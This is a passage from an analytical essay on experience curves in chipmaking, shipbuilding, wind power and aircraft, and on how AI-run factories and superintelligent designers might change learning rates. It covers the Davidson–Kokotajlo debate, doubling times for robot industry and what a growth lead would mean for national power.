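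These estimates are less certain than they appear. When Irwin and Klenow used a method that fitted their theory better, the learning rate hardly changed, but the spillover estimates became very imprecise. For 256-kilobit chips, a firm seemed to learn more than twice as much from a domestic rival's output as from its own, but the standard error was larger than the estimate. They got the precise figures by simplifying the model in a way that probably overstates spillovers. Some of what looks like learning from rivals may also be general progress, such as better machines from the same suppliers, although they tried to allow for this.

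Experience with one generation of chips also seemed to help little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a marginally significant effect in only two of the seven generations. An AI that remembered everything about making one generation might therefore still have to learn most of what it needed to make the next, unless it could see connections that the companies had missed.

Their data covered whole firms, so they couldn't test whether plants within a firm share lessons more easily, but they quote conflicting accounts. Engineers at IBM reported that its plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont, regularly compared what was ruining their 64-kilobit chips. Both plants measured each cause of lost yield separately, so they could see in detail where they differed, and yields rose at both. Kimura, who studied the Japanese industry, thought lessons transferred only partly, because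 yield often depended on conditions at a particular plant. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* supports Kimura on this point. Some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they develop it, and is effectively lost when the process moves.

### Shipyards and wind farms

Wartime shipbuilding shows that small spillovers can add up. Using new data on American yards, Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, found that learning from other yards contributed significantly to productivity and may have contributed more than a yard's own experience. Yet a yard learned little from any one ship built elsewhere.

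Both can be true because sixteen yards built Liberty ships. Suppose each yard finished 100 ships and learned a tenth as much (an invented figure) from another yard's ship as from one of its own. The other fifteen yards would then add the equivalent of 150 ships to a yard's experience, more than its own 100. The yards also built to a common design for a single customer that wanted all of them to succeed, so they were more like one company with many plants than a group of rivals.

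Developers of American wind farms seem to have learned much less from one another. In *Experience and the Evolution of Wind Power Project Costs*, Anderson (2012) collected the costs of 225 of the 339 projects completed between 2001 and 2009. He separated the effect of experience from those of project size, general technical progress, and changes in wages and energy prices. When a developer's own experience doubled, its cost per megawatt fell by only 0.9% to 2.4%, and he found no evidence that developers learned from their competitors.

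The lower end of that range comes from counting experience in megawatts and the upper end from counting projects. A project is closer to a round than a megawatt is, so we would expect this pattern if rounds mattered more than units. But the estimate based on projects is too imprecise to establish the difference. The estimates of learning from competitors are also imprecise, so Anderson couldn't rule out a modest amount of it.

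In *Measuring the Impact of Own and Others' Experience on Project Costs*, Anderson, Leslie and Wolak extended the study to 2015 and again found that developers learned from their own projects but not from the rest of the industry. They also found that experience lost its value quickly with time and distance. The loss with distance makes sense because developers have to learn facts that differ at every site. Delivering one turbine can take eight oversized truckloads, which need a route with bridges wide enough for the tower, and foundations have to suit the local ground. But a planner with good maps and soil tests could learn many of these facts beforehand, without having built anything nearby.

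Other lessons apply everywhere. Taking apart a large crane, moving it across a site and reassembling it can take five days and cost $70,000, so experienced builders plan the order of the work to avoid unnecessary moves. A competitor could quickly copy this planning, or work out the need for it from the cost of moving the crane.

Anderson also calculated that if one company had built every American wind farm, and so had all the experience, its costs would have been at most 3.6% lower with experience measured in megawatts, or 7.5% lower with experience measured in projects. Even full sharing would have saved little because there was little to learn. The calculation doesn't include learning by the manufacturers from whom developers mostly buy their turbines. The pattern was different in China, where learning about how to install and run wind farms seems to have been mostly shared across the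 industry, and firms gained little extra from their own projects.

### Factories that forget

Factories can also lose what they have learned. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Labour per aircraft fell to 226,000 hours by the 112th, about a sixth of what the first one took, but then rose again even as cumulative production kept growing.

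Benkard could explain nearly all of this by assuming that experience decays. In his equation, experience E changes each month according to

E(this month) = 0.96 × E(last month) + airplanes built last month

Since 0.96^12 is 0.61, about 61% of the experience a factory has at the start of a year remains at the end. The equation also implies that at a steady rate of q airplanes a month, experience levels off at q / (1 − 0.96) = 25q, however many airplanes the factory has built in total. A factory that makes three a month can never have more experience than the equivalent of 75 airplanes. If it slows to one a month, its experience gradually falls towards 25. At the learning rates of 35% to 40% that Benkard estimated for this kind of experience, that fall would roughly double the hours per airplane. Lockheed's output varied even more, from 4 airplanes a year to 42.

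He thought the main cause was the movement of workers. When orders fell, Lockheed laid people off, and when orders recovered it often couldn't get the same people back. A union agreement made this worse. Senior workers could move into better jobs, and others then had to fill their old ones, so one vacancy could put as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. During layoffs, senior workers could displace junior ones in the same way.

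The L-1011-500, a new version of the airplane, added to the loss. It had a shorter fuselage with two fewer doors, and Benkard estimated that about 70% of production tasks carried over from the other models. Workers had to learn the rest even though they built both versions in the same plants.

Benkard inferred forgetting from the timing of output rather than observing it directly. He tested other explanations, such as a strike, the rate of production and the difficulty of making two versions at once, but none fitted as well. In other industries, Anderson lists estimates of the share of experience that survives a year ranging from 3% in running wind farms to 65% in shipbuilding. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records and found that wartime yards forgot much less than earlier studies had claimed. At the car plant where a new shift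 soon matched the old one, most of the lessons were in the procedures and the parts, which remain when workers leave.

### Copying a whole factory

Intel uses a method it calls Copy Exactly to try to avoid learning the same lessons twice. Engineers develop a new process at one plant. The plants that will use it for volume production then copy everything that might affect the chips, including the models of the machines, their settings and the chemicals, unless copying is impossible or a change has an overwhelming advantage. Intel adopted the rule because plants used to make seemingly sensible improvements when they received a new process, and then struggled to match the original plant's yield.

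The method is almost the opposite of foresight, because Intel's engineers don't have to predict which of several thousand differences between plants would be harmless if they can eliminate nearly all of them. A plant may work well because of a detail nobody has noticed, such as the length of a pipe, and the engineers can preserve the benefit without finding out which detail it was.

Copying slows down independent experiments. An engineer at one plant who thinks of an improvement can't simply try it on the production line, because the plants would no longer match. Engineers across Intel's plants have to agree on changes and then make them together, so a proven improvement soon reaches every plant. They can also pool data on rare faults from matching plants, since a fault at one is probably possible at all of them.

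TSMC's plant in Arizona is a test of how well a chip process transfers to a plant overseas. TSMC doesn't publish yields for individual plants, so the evidence comes from its executives' remarks. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that Rick Cassidy, then president of TSMC's American division, had told a webinar that the plant's yield was about four percentage points higher than that of comparable plants in Taiwan. In January 2025, after the plant had entered volume production, chief executive C.C. Wei described its yield as comparable to Taiwan's. Neither gave the actual figure, and TSMC wanted to reassure American customers and politicians that the plant was a success. But the two remarks are consistent, and misleading customers would have been risky because they can count the working chips on their own wafers.

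If they are right, Arizona didn't have to repeat Taiwan's ramp. TSMC had been making chips with this family of processes in Taiwan since 2020, and by 2024 it had presumably found most of the faults. It sent many experienced people from Taiwan to Arizona and trained American engineers in Taiwan before they started work. TSMC had planned to begin production in Arizona in 2024, but in 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 and blamed a shortage of workers with the skills to install the equipment. So the lessons about yield seem to have transferred well, although building the plant took longer than planned. Arizona's success doesn't show how fast a company could start up a new process at ten plants at once, before anyone had learned to run it.

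### If every worker were a copy of the same AI

Several of the barriers in these cases exist because the workers are human. A factory that lays off a machinist loses years of skill, but an AI system that ran the factory's robots could keep its records and settings through a slump and resume when orders returned. Union rules that shuffle ten people wouldn't apply. Engineers wouldn't have to spend a year abroad learning a process, because a company could copy the system that already ran it. The copy could also have the complete records of every earlier plant, so nobody would have to guess which facts a colleague would need.

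An example from Benkard suggests how much forgetting might raise unit costs. He points out that the same production records could fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. If the second is right, workers who never forgot would learn at the full 25%, and after ten doublings of cumulative output their unit cost would be about 6% of where it started instead of 11%. The saving would be smaller in factories like the car plant, where there is less to forget.

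Whether copies of an AI in different companies would share what they learned depends on who owns the plants. A chip maker that keeps its yields secret from rivals today would have the same reason to keep its AI's records secret, even from rivals that used the same system. Sharing would be easiest if one company or government owned all the plants.

Copies might also make the same mistakes. Human teams at ten plants have different habits and hunches, so one may try something the others would have dismissed. Ten copies given the same data would tend to pick the same experiment. A company could tell them to try different things, but they might all overlook the same possibility.

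The remaining barriers are in the equipment and the site. Two machines of the same model don't behave identically, and both change as their parts wear, so even a perfect copy of the operator needs measurements from its own machine. The laboratory agent that coated mirrors had to measure deposition rates on its machine for the same reason. Sites differ in their water, air, power and local suppliers, and wind farm sites also differ in their ground and roads. Most of these differences require a few tests at each new plant rather than another full ramp-up, provided someone knows to check for them.

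Sharing between copies would also make running plants in parallel more useful. Ten plants could each try a different version of a process, and all ten could adopt the best one as soon as the results came in.

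## What greater intelligence would do to the curve and to industrial growth

AI workers that forgot nothing and shared everything would still have things to find out, so their costs would presumably follow some experience curve. If they were also much more intelligent than people, they might start further down the curve that people follow, or they might follow a steeper one. Which of these happens hardly matters over a few doublings of cumulative production, but it matters enormously over the twenty or thirty doublings that factories building more factories might get through in years.

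Historical data can't settle how greater intelligence would change the experience curve, because every curve so far comes from human organisations. But some researchers have built models in which a curve emerges from trial and error alone, and we can make the learner in such a model cleverer and work out the effect on the curve.

### Curves from blind search

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, showed that random search is enough to produce Wright's law. Somebody tries a new way of making a part, keeps it if it is cheaper than the present way, and otherwise forgets it. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, work through the simplest case, in which the cost of each new method is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After t attempts, the best method so far has an average cost of

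1 / (1 + t)

So the cost falls to a tenth after 9 attempts and to a hundredth after 99. Once the number of attempts is large, doubling it halves the cost. Progress slows because fewer new methods are improvements as the cost falls. Half of them are cheaper when the cost is 0.5, but only one in a hundred is when the cost is 0.01.

Muth's theory also fits some features of real curves that a plain power law misses. Costs often fall slowly at first, then in irregular steps, and eventually stop falling. In his theory, they stop because the search covers a fixed population of possible methods, and sooner or later somebody finds the best one.

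In a real product, changing one part usually affects others. Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues (1998), in *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation*, therefore simulated learning about a whole "recipe", a complete description of the engineering process. With suitable settings, their simulated curves match real ones, but this supports the theory only modestly because they chose the settings that gave a match.

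McNerney and his collaborators simplified the recipe model until they could solve it. Their product has many components, and a change to any one of them affects d components in all, including itself. At each attempt, somebody picks a component at random, draws new costs for all d, and keeps the change only if the group as a whole gets cheaper. In the long run, cost follows Wright's law with an exponent of

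b = 1 / (γ · d)

where γ measures how quickly better components become scarce as costs fall. If γ is 1, halving a component's cost makes a still cheaper replacement half as likely. But d components have to come out cheap together, so halving the cost of the group makes the next improvement 2^d times as rare. With d = 3, each successive halving needs eight times as many attempts. Eight is three doublings, so each doubling cuts cost by about 21%, very close to what Wright found for airframes. With d = 2 the learning rate would be 29%, and with d = 5 only 13%.

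The number of components doesn't affect this slope, though a product with more of them takes longer to start improving. The worst-connected component matters much more. Suppose one part accounts for 90% of a product's cost and gets 29% cheaper with each doubling, while another accounts for 10% and gets 16% cheaper. After about thirteen doublings, the second part costs more than the first, and from then on it largely determines how fast the whole product improves.

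Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested a related prediction and found that technologies with more interactions do improve more slowly. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016), a preprint of the same research, counts several kinds of interaction, including unwanted side effects and requirements that conflict when engineers change the design. The test measured improvement per year rather than per doubling of output, so it can't confirm the formula for the slope of an experience curve. Interactions are also hard to measure consistently across technologies.

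These models do show that an experience curve can arise without anyone gaining skill through practice or even understanding the product. Progress in them depends on the number of attempts to improve the product, and cumulative production is only a convenient substitute for that number. McNerney and colleagues list other substitutes, such as research spending, investment and time.

### Better guesses and simpler designs

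McNerney and his collaborators say an intelligent designer ought to do better than random trials, but they don't work out how much better. Suppose a designer in their model can recognise nine out of ten bad changes without trying them and never rejects a good one. Once improvements have become rare, the designer needs a tenth as many trials to find each one. Ten thousand trials then achieve as much as a hundred thousand random ones. On logarithmic scales, this moves the whole curve down without changing its slope.

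The gain is smaller at the beginning, when good changes are more common. If half of all changes are good, discarding 90% of the bad ones raises the success rate only from 50% to 91%. If one change in a thousand is good, discarding the same share raises the success rate almost tenfold. So the designer's curve is steeper than the ordinary one for a while, then runs parallel to it. Someone who had data only from the early period might conclude that intelligence had permanently changed the learning rate.

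For the curve to stay steeper, the designer would have to keep getting better at recognising bad changes as good ones became scarcer, letting through one in ten bad changes at first, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand. This could happen, because each trial also teaches the designer something about the product. But the etching contest suggests it is difficult, since even experienced engineers slowed down near the target.

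Simplifying the design would change the slope more reliably. If a designer rearranged a product so that each change affected two components instead of three, the learning rate would rise from 21% to 29% under the formula. McNerney and his co-authors suggest reducing connections between components to speed up long-run improvement. An AI with plenty of time could look for such designs before anyone built a factory. It would have to simplify the slowest-improving component, because that component sets the long-run pace in their model. Simplicity also has drawbacks. An aircraft part that bolts on at standard points is easier to redesign separately, but the bolts add weight.

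McNerney's team think γ also depends partly on how effective inventors are, as well as on how hard the problem is. If greater intelligence lowers γ, the curve gets steeper even for an unchanged design. They also note that attempts could start from the current design instead of ignoring it, which might change the model's predictions. If each attempt always had a 10% chance of finding a change that cuts cost by a tenth, cost would fall by about 1% per attempt and halve about every 69 attempts, however cheap the product already was. Over enough attempts, this would reduce cost far more than any power law.

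Human engineers start from the current design and choose their changes with some care, yet their products still follow curves much like the ones that blind search produces. Evidently an engineer can be far better than random and still find that improvements become scarcer. This is only weak evidence that the same would be true of a superintelligence, because nobody has measured how much of the slope depends on the engineers' ability.

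### Davidson and Kokotajlo on the slope

The discussion in which Kokotajlo brought up the rope bridge began with this question. He had read Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of how fast robot factories could multiply, which used learning rates from human industry. He thought a superintelligence should need fewer doublings to halve the cost of anything, because it would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience.

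Davidson's intuition was that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each experiment and each unit produced. In that case, replacing people with AI would have a large one-time effect. If a human-run industry would reach a certain efficiency after making 100 billion robots, an AI-run one would reach it after 10 billion. After that, each doubling of cumulative production would improve efficiency by the usual percentage.

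At a learning rate of 20%, ten times the experience cuts cost to 10^(−0.32), or about 48%, of what it would otherwise be. That percentage stays the same however long production continues, while the benefit of a steeper slope keeps growing. The table shows how many units each kind of learner needs, assuming that the first unit costs the same for the 20% and 30% learners.

| Unit cost, compared with the first unit on the 20% curve | Units needed at 20% | At 20% with tenfold learning | At 30% |
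|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1,024 | about 100 | about 76 |
| 1.2% | 1.05 million | about 105,000 | about 5,800 |
| 0.12% | 1.07 billion | about 107 million | about 450,000 |

To reach the cost that the ordinary learner reaches after ten doublings of cumulative output, the steeper learner needs 13 times fewer units. The factor is 180 after twenty doublings and 2,400 after thirty. If people could learn to make a product cheaply enough within about 470 units, the one-time gain saves more. An aircraft maker might therefore prefer Davidson's one-time gain, and a robot maker Kokotajlo's steeper learning.

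(Both calculations assume that production causes the whole fall in cost. Clancy's imaginary solar industry is a reminder that it might cause none of it. If it causes half, tenfold learning cuts cost only to about 69%.)

Davidson objected to the growing ratio, asking why an AI that learns ten times as much as people from each unit at the start should learn a thousand times as much later.

Kokotajlo replied that this is what happens whenever one learner gets stuck. He asked whether mediocre ten-year-olds running a robot company with their parents' money would only need to build ten times as many robots as Tesla to reach the same price and quality. Davidson thought they might never make a working robot, or never get the cost below some enormous figure. Kokotajlo also suggested that firewood had cost about the same for most of human history, even as people cut more and more of it, until machines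 took over the logging. He meant his rope bridge example to make the same point.

A formula that Jovanovic (1995) discusses makes it easier to see what a plateau does to the ratio. It separates how fast someone learns from how much there is for them to learn. A worker's efficiency q rises over time at the rate

dq/dt = k · (m − q)

where m is the highest efficiency the worker can ever reach and k is the speed of learning. Doubling k halves the time needed to reach any given efficiency, which is like Davidson's one-time gain. Now leave k alone and raise m. Suppose two learners start at an efficiency of 20, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 150. The second reaches 99 almost five times sooner than the first, and reaches 99.9 seven times sooner. It reaches 101 eventually, and the first never does. The ratio grows without limit although both close the same fraction of their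 remaining gap each month.

Davidson accepted that the ratio could become extreme if people hit a plateau and a superintelligence didn't. But he described this as the AI continuing on the same curve after people had stopped, not as a permanently steeper curve. He expected human industry to keep improving for a long time, because research can produce a new technology when the old one nears its limit.

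He conceded more about the bridge. A superintelligence, he thought, might discover ways of developing technology that were as big an improvement as the scientific method had been. The advantage might then be ten-thousandfold, and it could arrive all at once or gradually enough to look like a steeper slope. Kokotajlo ended up relying on some combination of steeper slopes and several one-time gains. By then the two disagreed more about how to describe what could happen than about what could happen, though neither had evidence for how large the gains would be.

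Kokotajlo made a testable bet that the slope of Wright's law differs somewhat from one car company to another, because skill must make a difference. Argote and colleagues report that, among organisations in general, some make remarkable gains with experience while others show little or no learning. But the reasons they list include staff turnover, forgetting, economies of scale and knowledge from other products, none of which is a matter of intelligence.

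A steep experience curve isn't a reliable sign of a good learner, because foresight can flatten the curve by lowering the starting cost. Suppose one factory starts at a cost of 100 and reaches 40, while another foresees most of its problems, starts at 50 and also reaches 40. The second factory has a much flatter curve, and a designer with perfect foresight would have no curve, because the first unit would already be as cheap as possible. So we can't judge how much foresight different companies had by comparing their slopes. It would be better to compare how many units they needed to reach the same cost.

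### How fast robots could build robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) started the argument with an estimate in *The Industrial Explosion*, which divides the growth into three stages. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three rough guesses: a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and factories can build more factories without people. In the third, very small machines replace the robots. The arithmetic about doubling concerns the second stage.

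They estimate how long the first doubling would take by comparing what American manufacturers produce with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of equipment. If all of that were new equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They think superhumanly capable management could speed this up by a factor of two to four, cutting the time to a year or less.

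Davidson and Hadshar's other method starts from the price of a humanoid robot, about $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and twice as well as an average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it could pay for a copy of itself in five months. But building the copy also requires a new factory, and putting up factories in weeks would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year.

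Growth then speeds up because robots get cheaper to make. If a robot costs half as much, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so they looked at how many doublings of cumulative production it took to halve costs elsewhere. It took 1 to 2.5 doublings for computer hardware, 2 to 10 for energy technologies, and 3 for the economy as a whole. They settled on 1 to 5 doublings for robots, which corresponds to learning rates between 50% and 13%. The middle case of 3 doublings gives a learning rate of almost exactly 20%, the figure Wright found.

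(Their table also has a figure of 0.2 doublings for Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. It refers to research spending instead of units. Counted in units, transistors took about 1.2 doublings.)

Davidson and Hadshar don't add up the successive doubling times, but it is simple to do. If the first doubling takes T years and each doubling cuts cost by a fraction L, every doubling takes (1 − L) times as long as the one before. The total for all of them is

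T · [1 + (1 − L) + (1 − L)² + …] = T / L

If T is one year, this comes to about 2, 5 and 8 years for the three cases. The last column of the table adds a tenfold head start in experience, as Davidson suggested for a superintelligence.

| Doublings that halve the cost | Learning rate | Years to a thousandfold increase | Years for all doublings | All doublings, with a tenfold head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
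| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 21% | 4.4 | 4.8 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 13% | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These numbers are calculated from Davidson and Hadshar's assumptions and are not a forecast. Output can't double endlessly within five years, because the robots would run out of energy and materials. The formula leaves out these limits, so the calculation shows only how soon growth would reach them. If technology never improved, a thousandfold increase would take ten years.

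Davidson's one-time gain would make robots abundant sooner than a fairly large improvement in the learning rate would. Raising the learning rate from 21% to 30% shortens the middle case from 4.8 years to 3.3, while a tenfold head start shortens it to 2.25. Most of the time goes into the first few doublings, before a steeper curve has had much effect, so the dispute over slope matters less for this date.

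Superintelligence shouldn't get credit for the whole head start, though, because Davidson and Hadshar's one-year figure already includes a two- to fourfold gain from superhuman management, and some of that gain would probably consist of the same improvements in method. Davidson told another critic that the estimate assumed abundant AI labour no more capable than the best humans, which is hard to reconcile with the word "superhumanly" in their calculation.

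### Objections and waiting times

Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They estimate the first doubling time, T, at around a year in their summary but at "a few years" at the end of their appendix. Since the total time is T / L, any error in T changes the total by the same proportion. If the first doubling takes three years, the middle case takes almost fifteen.

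The calculation also assumes that all of the robots' output goes into making more robots and factories. Davidson pointed out in the discussion that people today reinvest only about a fifth of what they produce. He estimated that if they kept consuming the rest, each doubling would take five times as long, which would stretch the middle case to about 24 years. A government in an arms race might reinvest much more than a fifth, but probably not everything.

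Experience may also build up unevenly. People have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so a few large factories could double that total several times over. But people have already made vast amounts of steel, copper and concrete, so doubling the number of robots might add very little to the experience of the industries that supply them. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that equipment with a worse experience curve than robots could hold everything else back if nothing can replace it. The same thing happens in McNerney's model, where the component that improves most slowly comes to dominate the cost.

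Several critics thought that raw materials or energy would be the obstacle. One noted that finding a mineral deposit and confirming that it is worth mining usually takes over a decade, and that planning and building the mine takes more than four years after that. Davidson answered that a three-year delay doesn't limit mines to doubling every three years, because if robots double annually, their owners can build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the last. That is correct if they know where the minerals are and start building for an industry eight times its current size, so geological surveys would be among the more valuable uses of foresight.

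Another critic observed that a solar panel takes between one and four years to generate the energy needed to make another panel, so a factory running on solar panels couldn't copy itself faster than that. This looks like a serious objection to a first doubling in one year with today's solar technology. As others replied, the limit isn't permanent. Duckweed, a small floating plant, also runs on sunlight and can double its mass in a few days. But research would have to produce panels that generate that energy faster before the robots could benefit. A reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a summary of a later podcast with Davidson, argued that the bottleneck in manufacturing has always been tooling and supply chains rather than design.

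A more general problem with letting growth speed up whenever costs fall is that a machine that costs half as much doesn't necessarily take half as long to build, install and adjust. Concrete has to harden, and a new chip process has to go through its feedback cycles. Suppose these delays make every doubling take at least six months, which is an invented figure. A thousandfold increase then takes 5.5 years at a learning rate of 50%, 5.9 years at 21% and 6.4 years at 13%, compared with 2.0, 4.4 and 5.8 years without the minimum. Raising the learning rate from 13% to 50% therefore shortens the increase by only 0.9 years, instead of 3.8.

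In the middle case, a tenfold head start would only cut the time from 5.9 years to 5. To do better, a superintelligence would have to shorten the waiting, either with processes that need fewer rounds or with factories designed so that crews can build different parts at the same time.

Other critics thought the estimate far too slow. Some expected a superintelligence to skip robots and go straight to tiny machines that copy themselves. Davidson and Hadshar had based their upper bound on replication speed on living things, since fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. A critic asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, and Davidson agreed that it needn't have. He said the bound might also be too fast, because fruit flies can't build the rest of an economy. He allowed some chance of skipping the robots, but he had been imagining small machines developed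 through a great deal of experiment, not designed by an AI purely by thought. Kokotajlo guessed that Davidson's picture was perhaps two to four times slower than the one in AI 2027, the scenario he helped write.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss what such growth would mean for power more explicitly in the later podcast. They consider the case for doubling times of a week and ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. According to Forethought's summary, they also argue that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a thirty-year technological lead, enough for military dominance.

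An economy growing at 2.3% a year doubles in roughly thirty years, which may be where the number comes from. The comparison holds only if the leader's extra output comes from better technology. A country with twice as many factories of today's kind can make twice as many of today's weapons, but that doesn't give it the weapons of thirty years from now. An industrial explosion would probably involve both more factories and better ones, so the advantage would depend on the mix of the two.

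By this arithmetic, a modest lead in time can become a large lead in industry. Suppose two countries begin with the same number of robots and follow the middle case, but one starts a year before the other. The leader has twice as many robots as its rival after its first year, nearly four times as many after three years, and about ten times as many after four. If both countries' robots doubled once a year without speeding up, the ratio would stay at two.

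A lead in foresight could do the same without a head start. If the two countries begin on the same day and one learns ten times as much from each robot, it has about three times as many robots as the other after one year and almost 150 times as many after two. But the second ratio depends on the leader doubling its industry every few weeks by the end of the second year. If each doubling takes at least six months, the leader has only about three times as many robots after two years.

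A threefold advantage might be enough to matter. A country that began with a quarter of the world's industry would equal everyone else put together if its industry grew by three times the factor that theirs did. But a threefold advantage would be far less overwhelming than one of 150 to one, and it would leave rivals two years to respond.

Rivals could also learn from the leader. Irwin and Klenow estimated that a chip maker learned about 30% as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own. If the same held for robots, then by the time the leader had made ten times as many as its rival, the rival would have four times the experience that its own production had given it. In the middle case, that would make the rival's industry grow about 59% faster, so the leader would still pull further ahead, but more slowly. A leading country that understood this would have a motive to keep its factories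 secret, but it would have more trouble hiding the robots it sold abroad, which competitors could buy and take apart.

The country with the best AI would not necessarily pull ahead. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state could fall behind in developing AI and still build industry fastest, because it might have a structural advantage. It might, for example, force its citizens to consume less or clear land for factories more quickly. In the formula, raising the share of output reinvested from one-fifth to two-fifths halves every doubling time. That effect is nearly as large as that of the tenfold gain in learning, and it requires no foresight about manufacturing.
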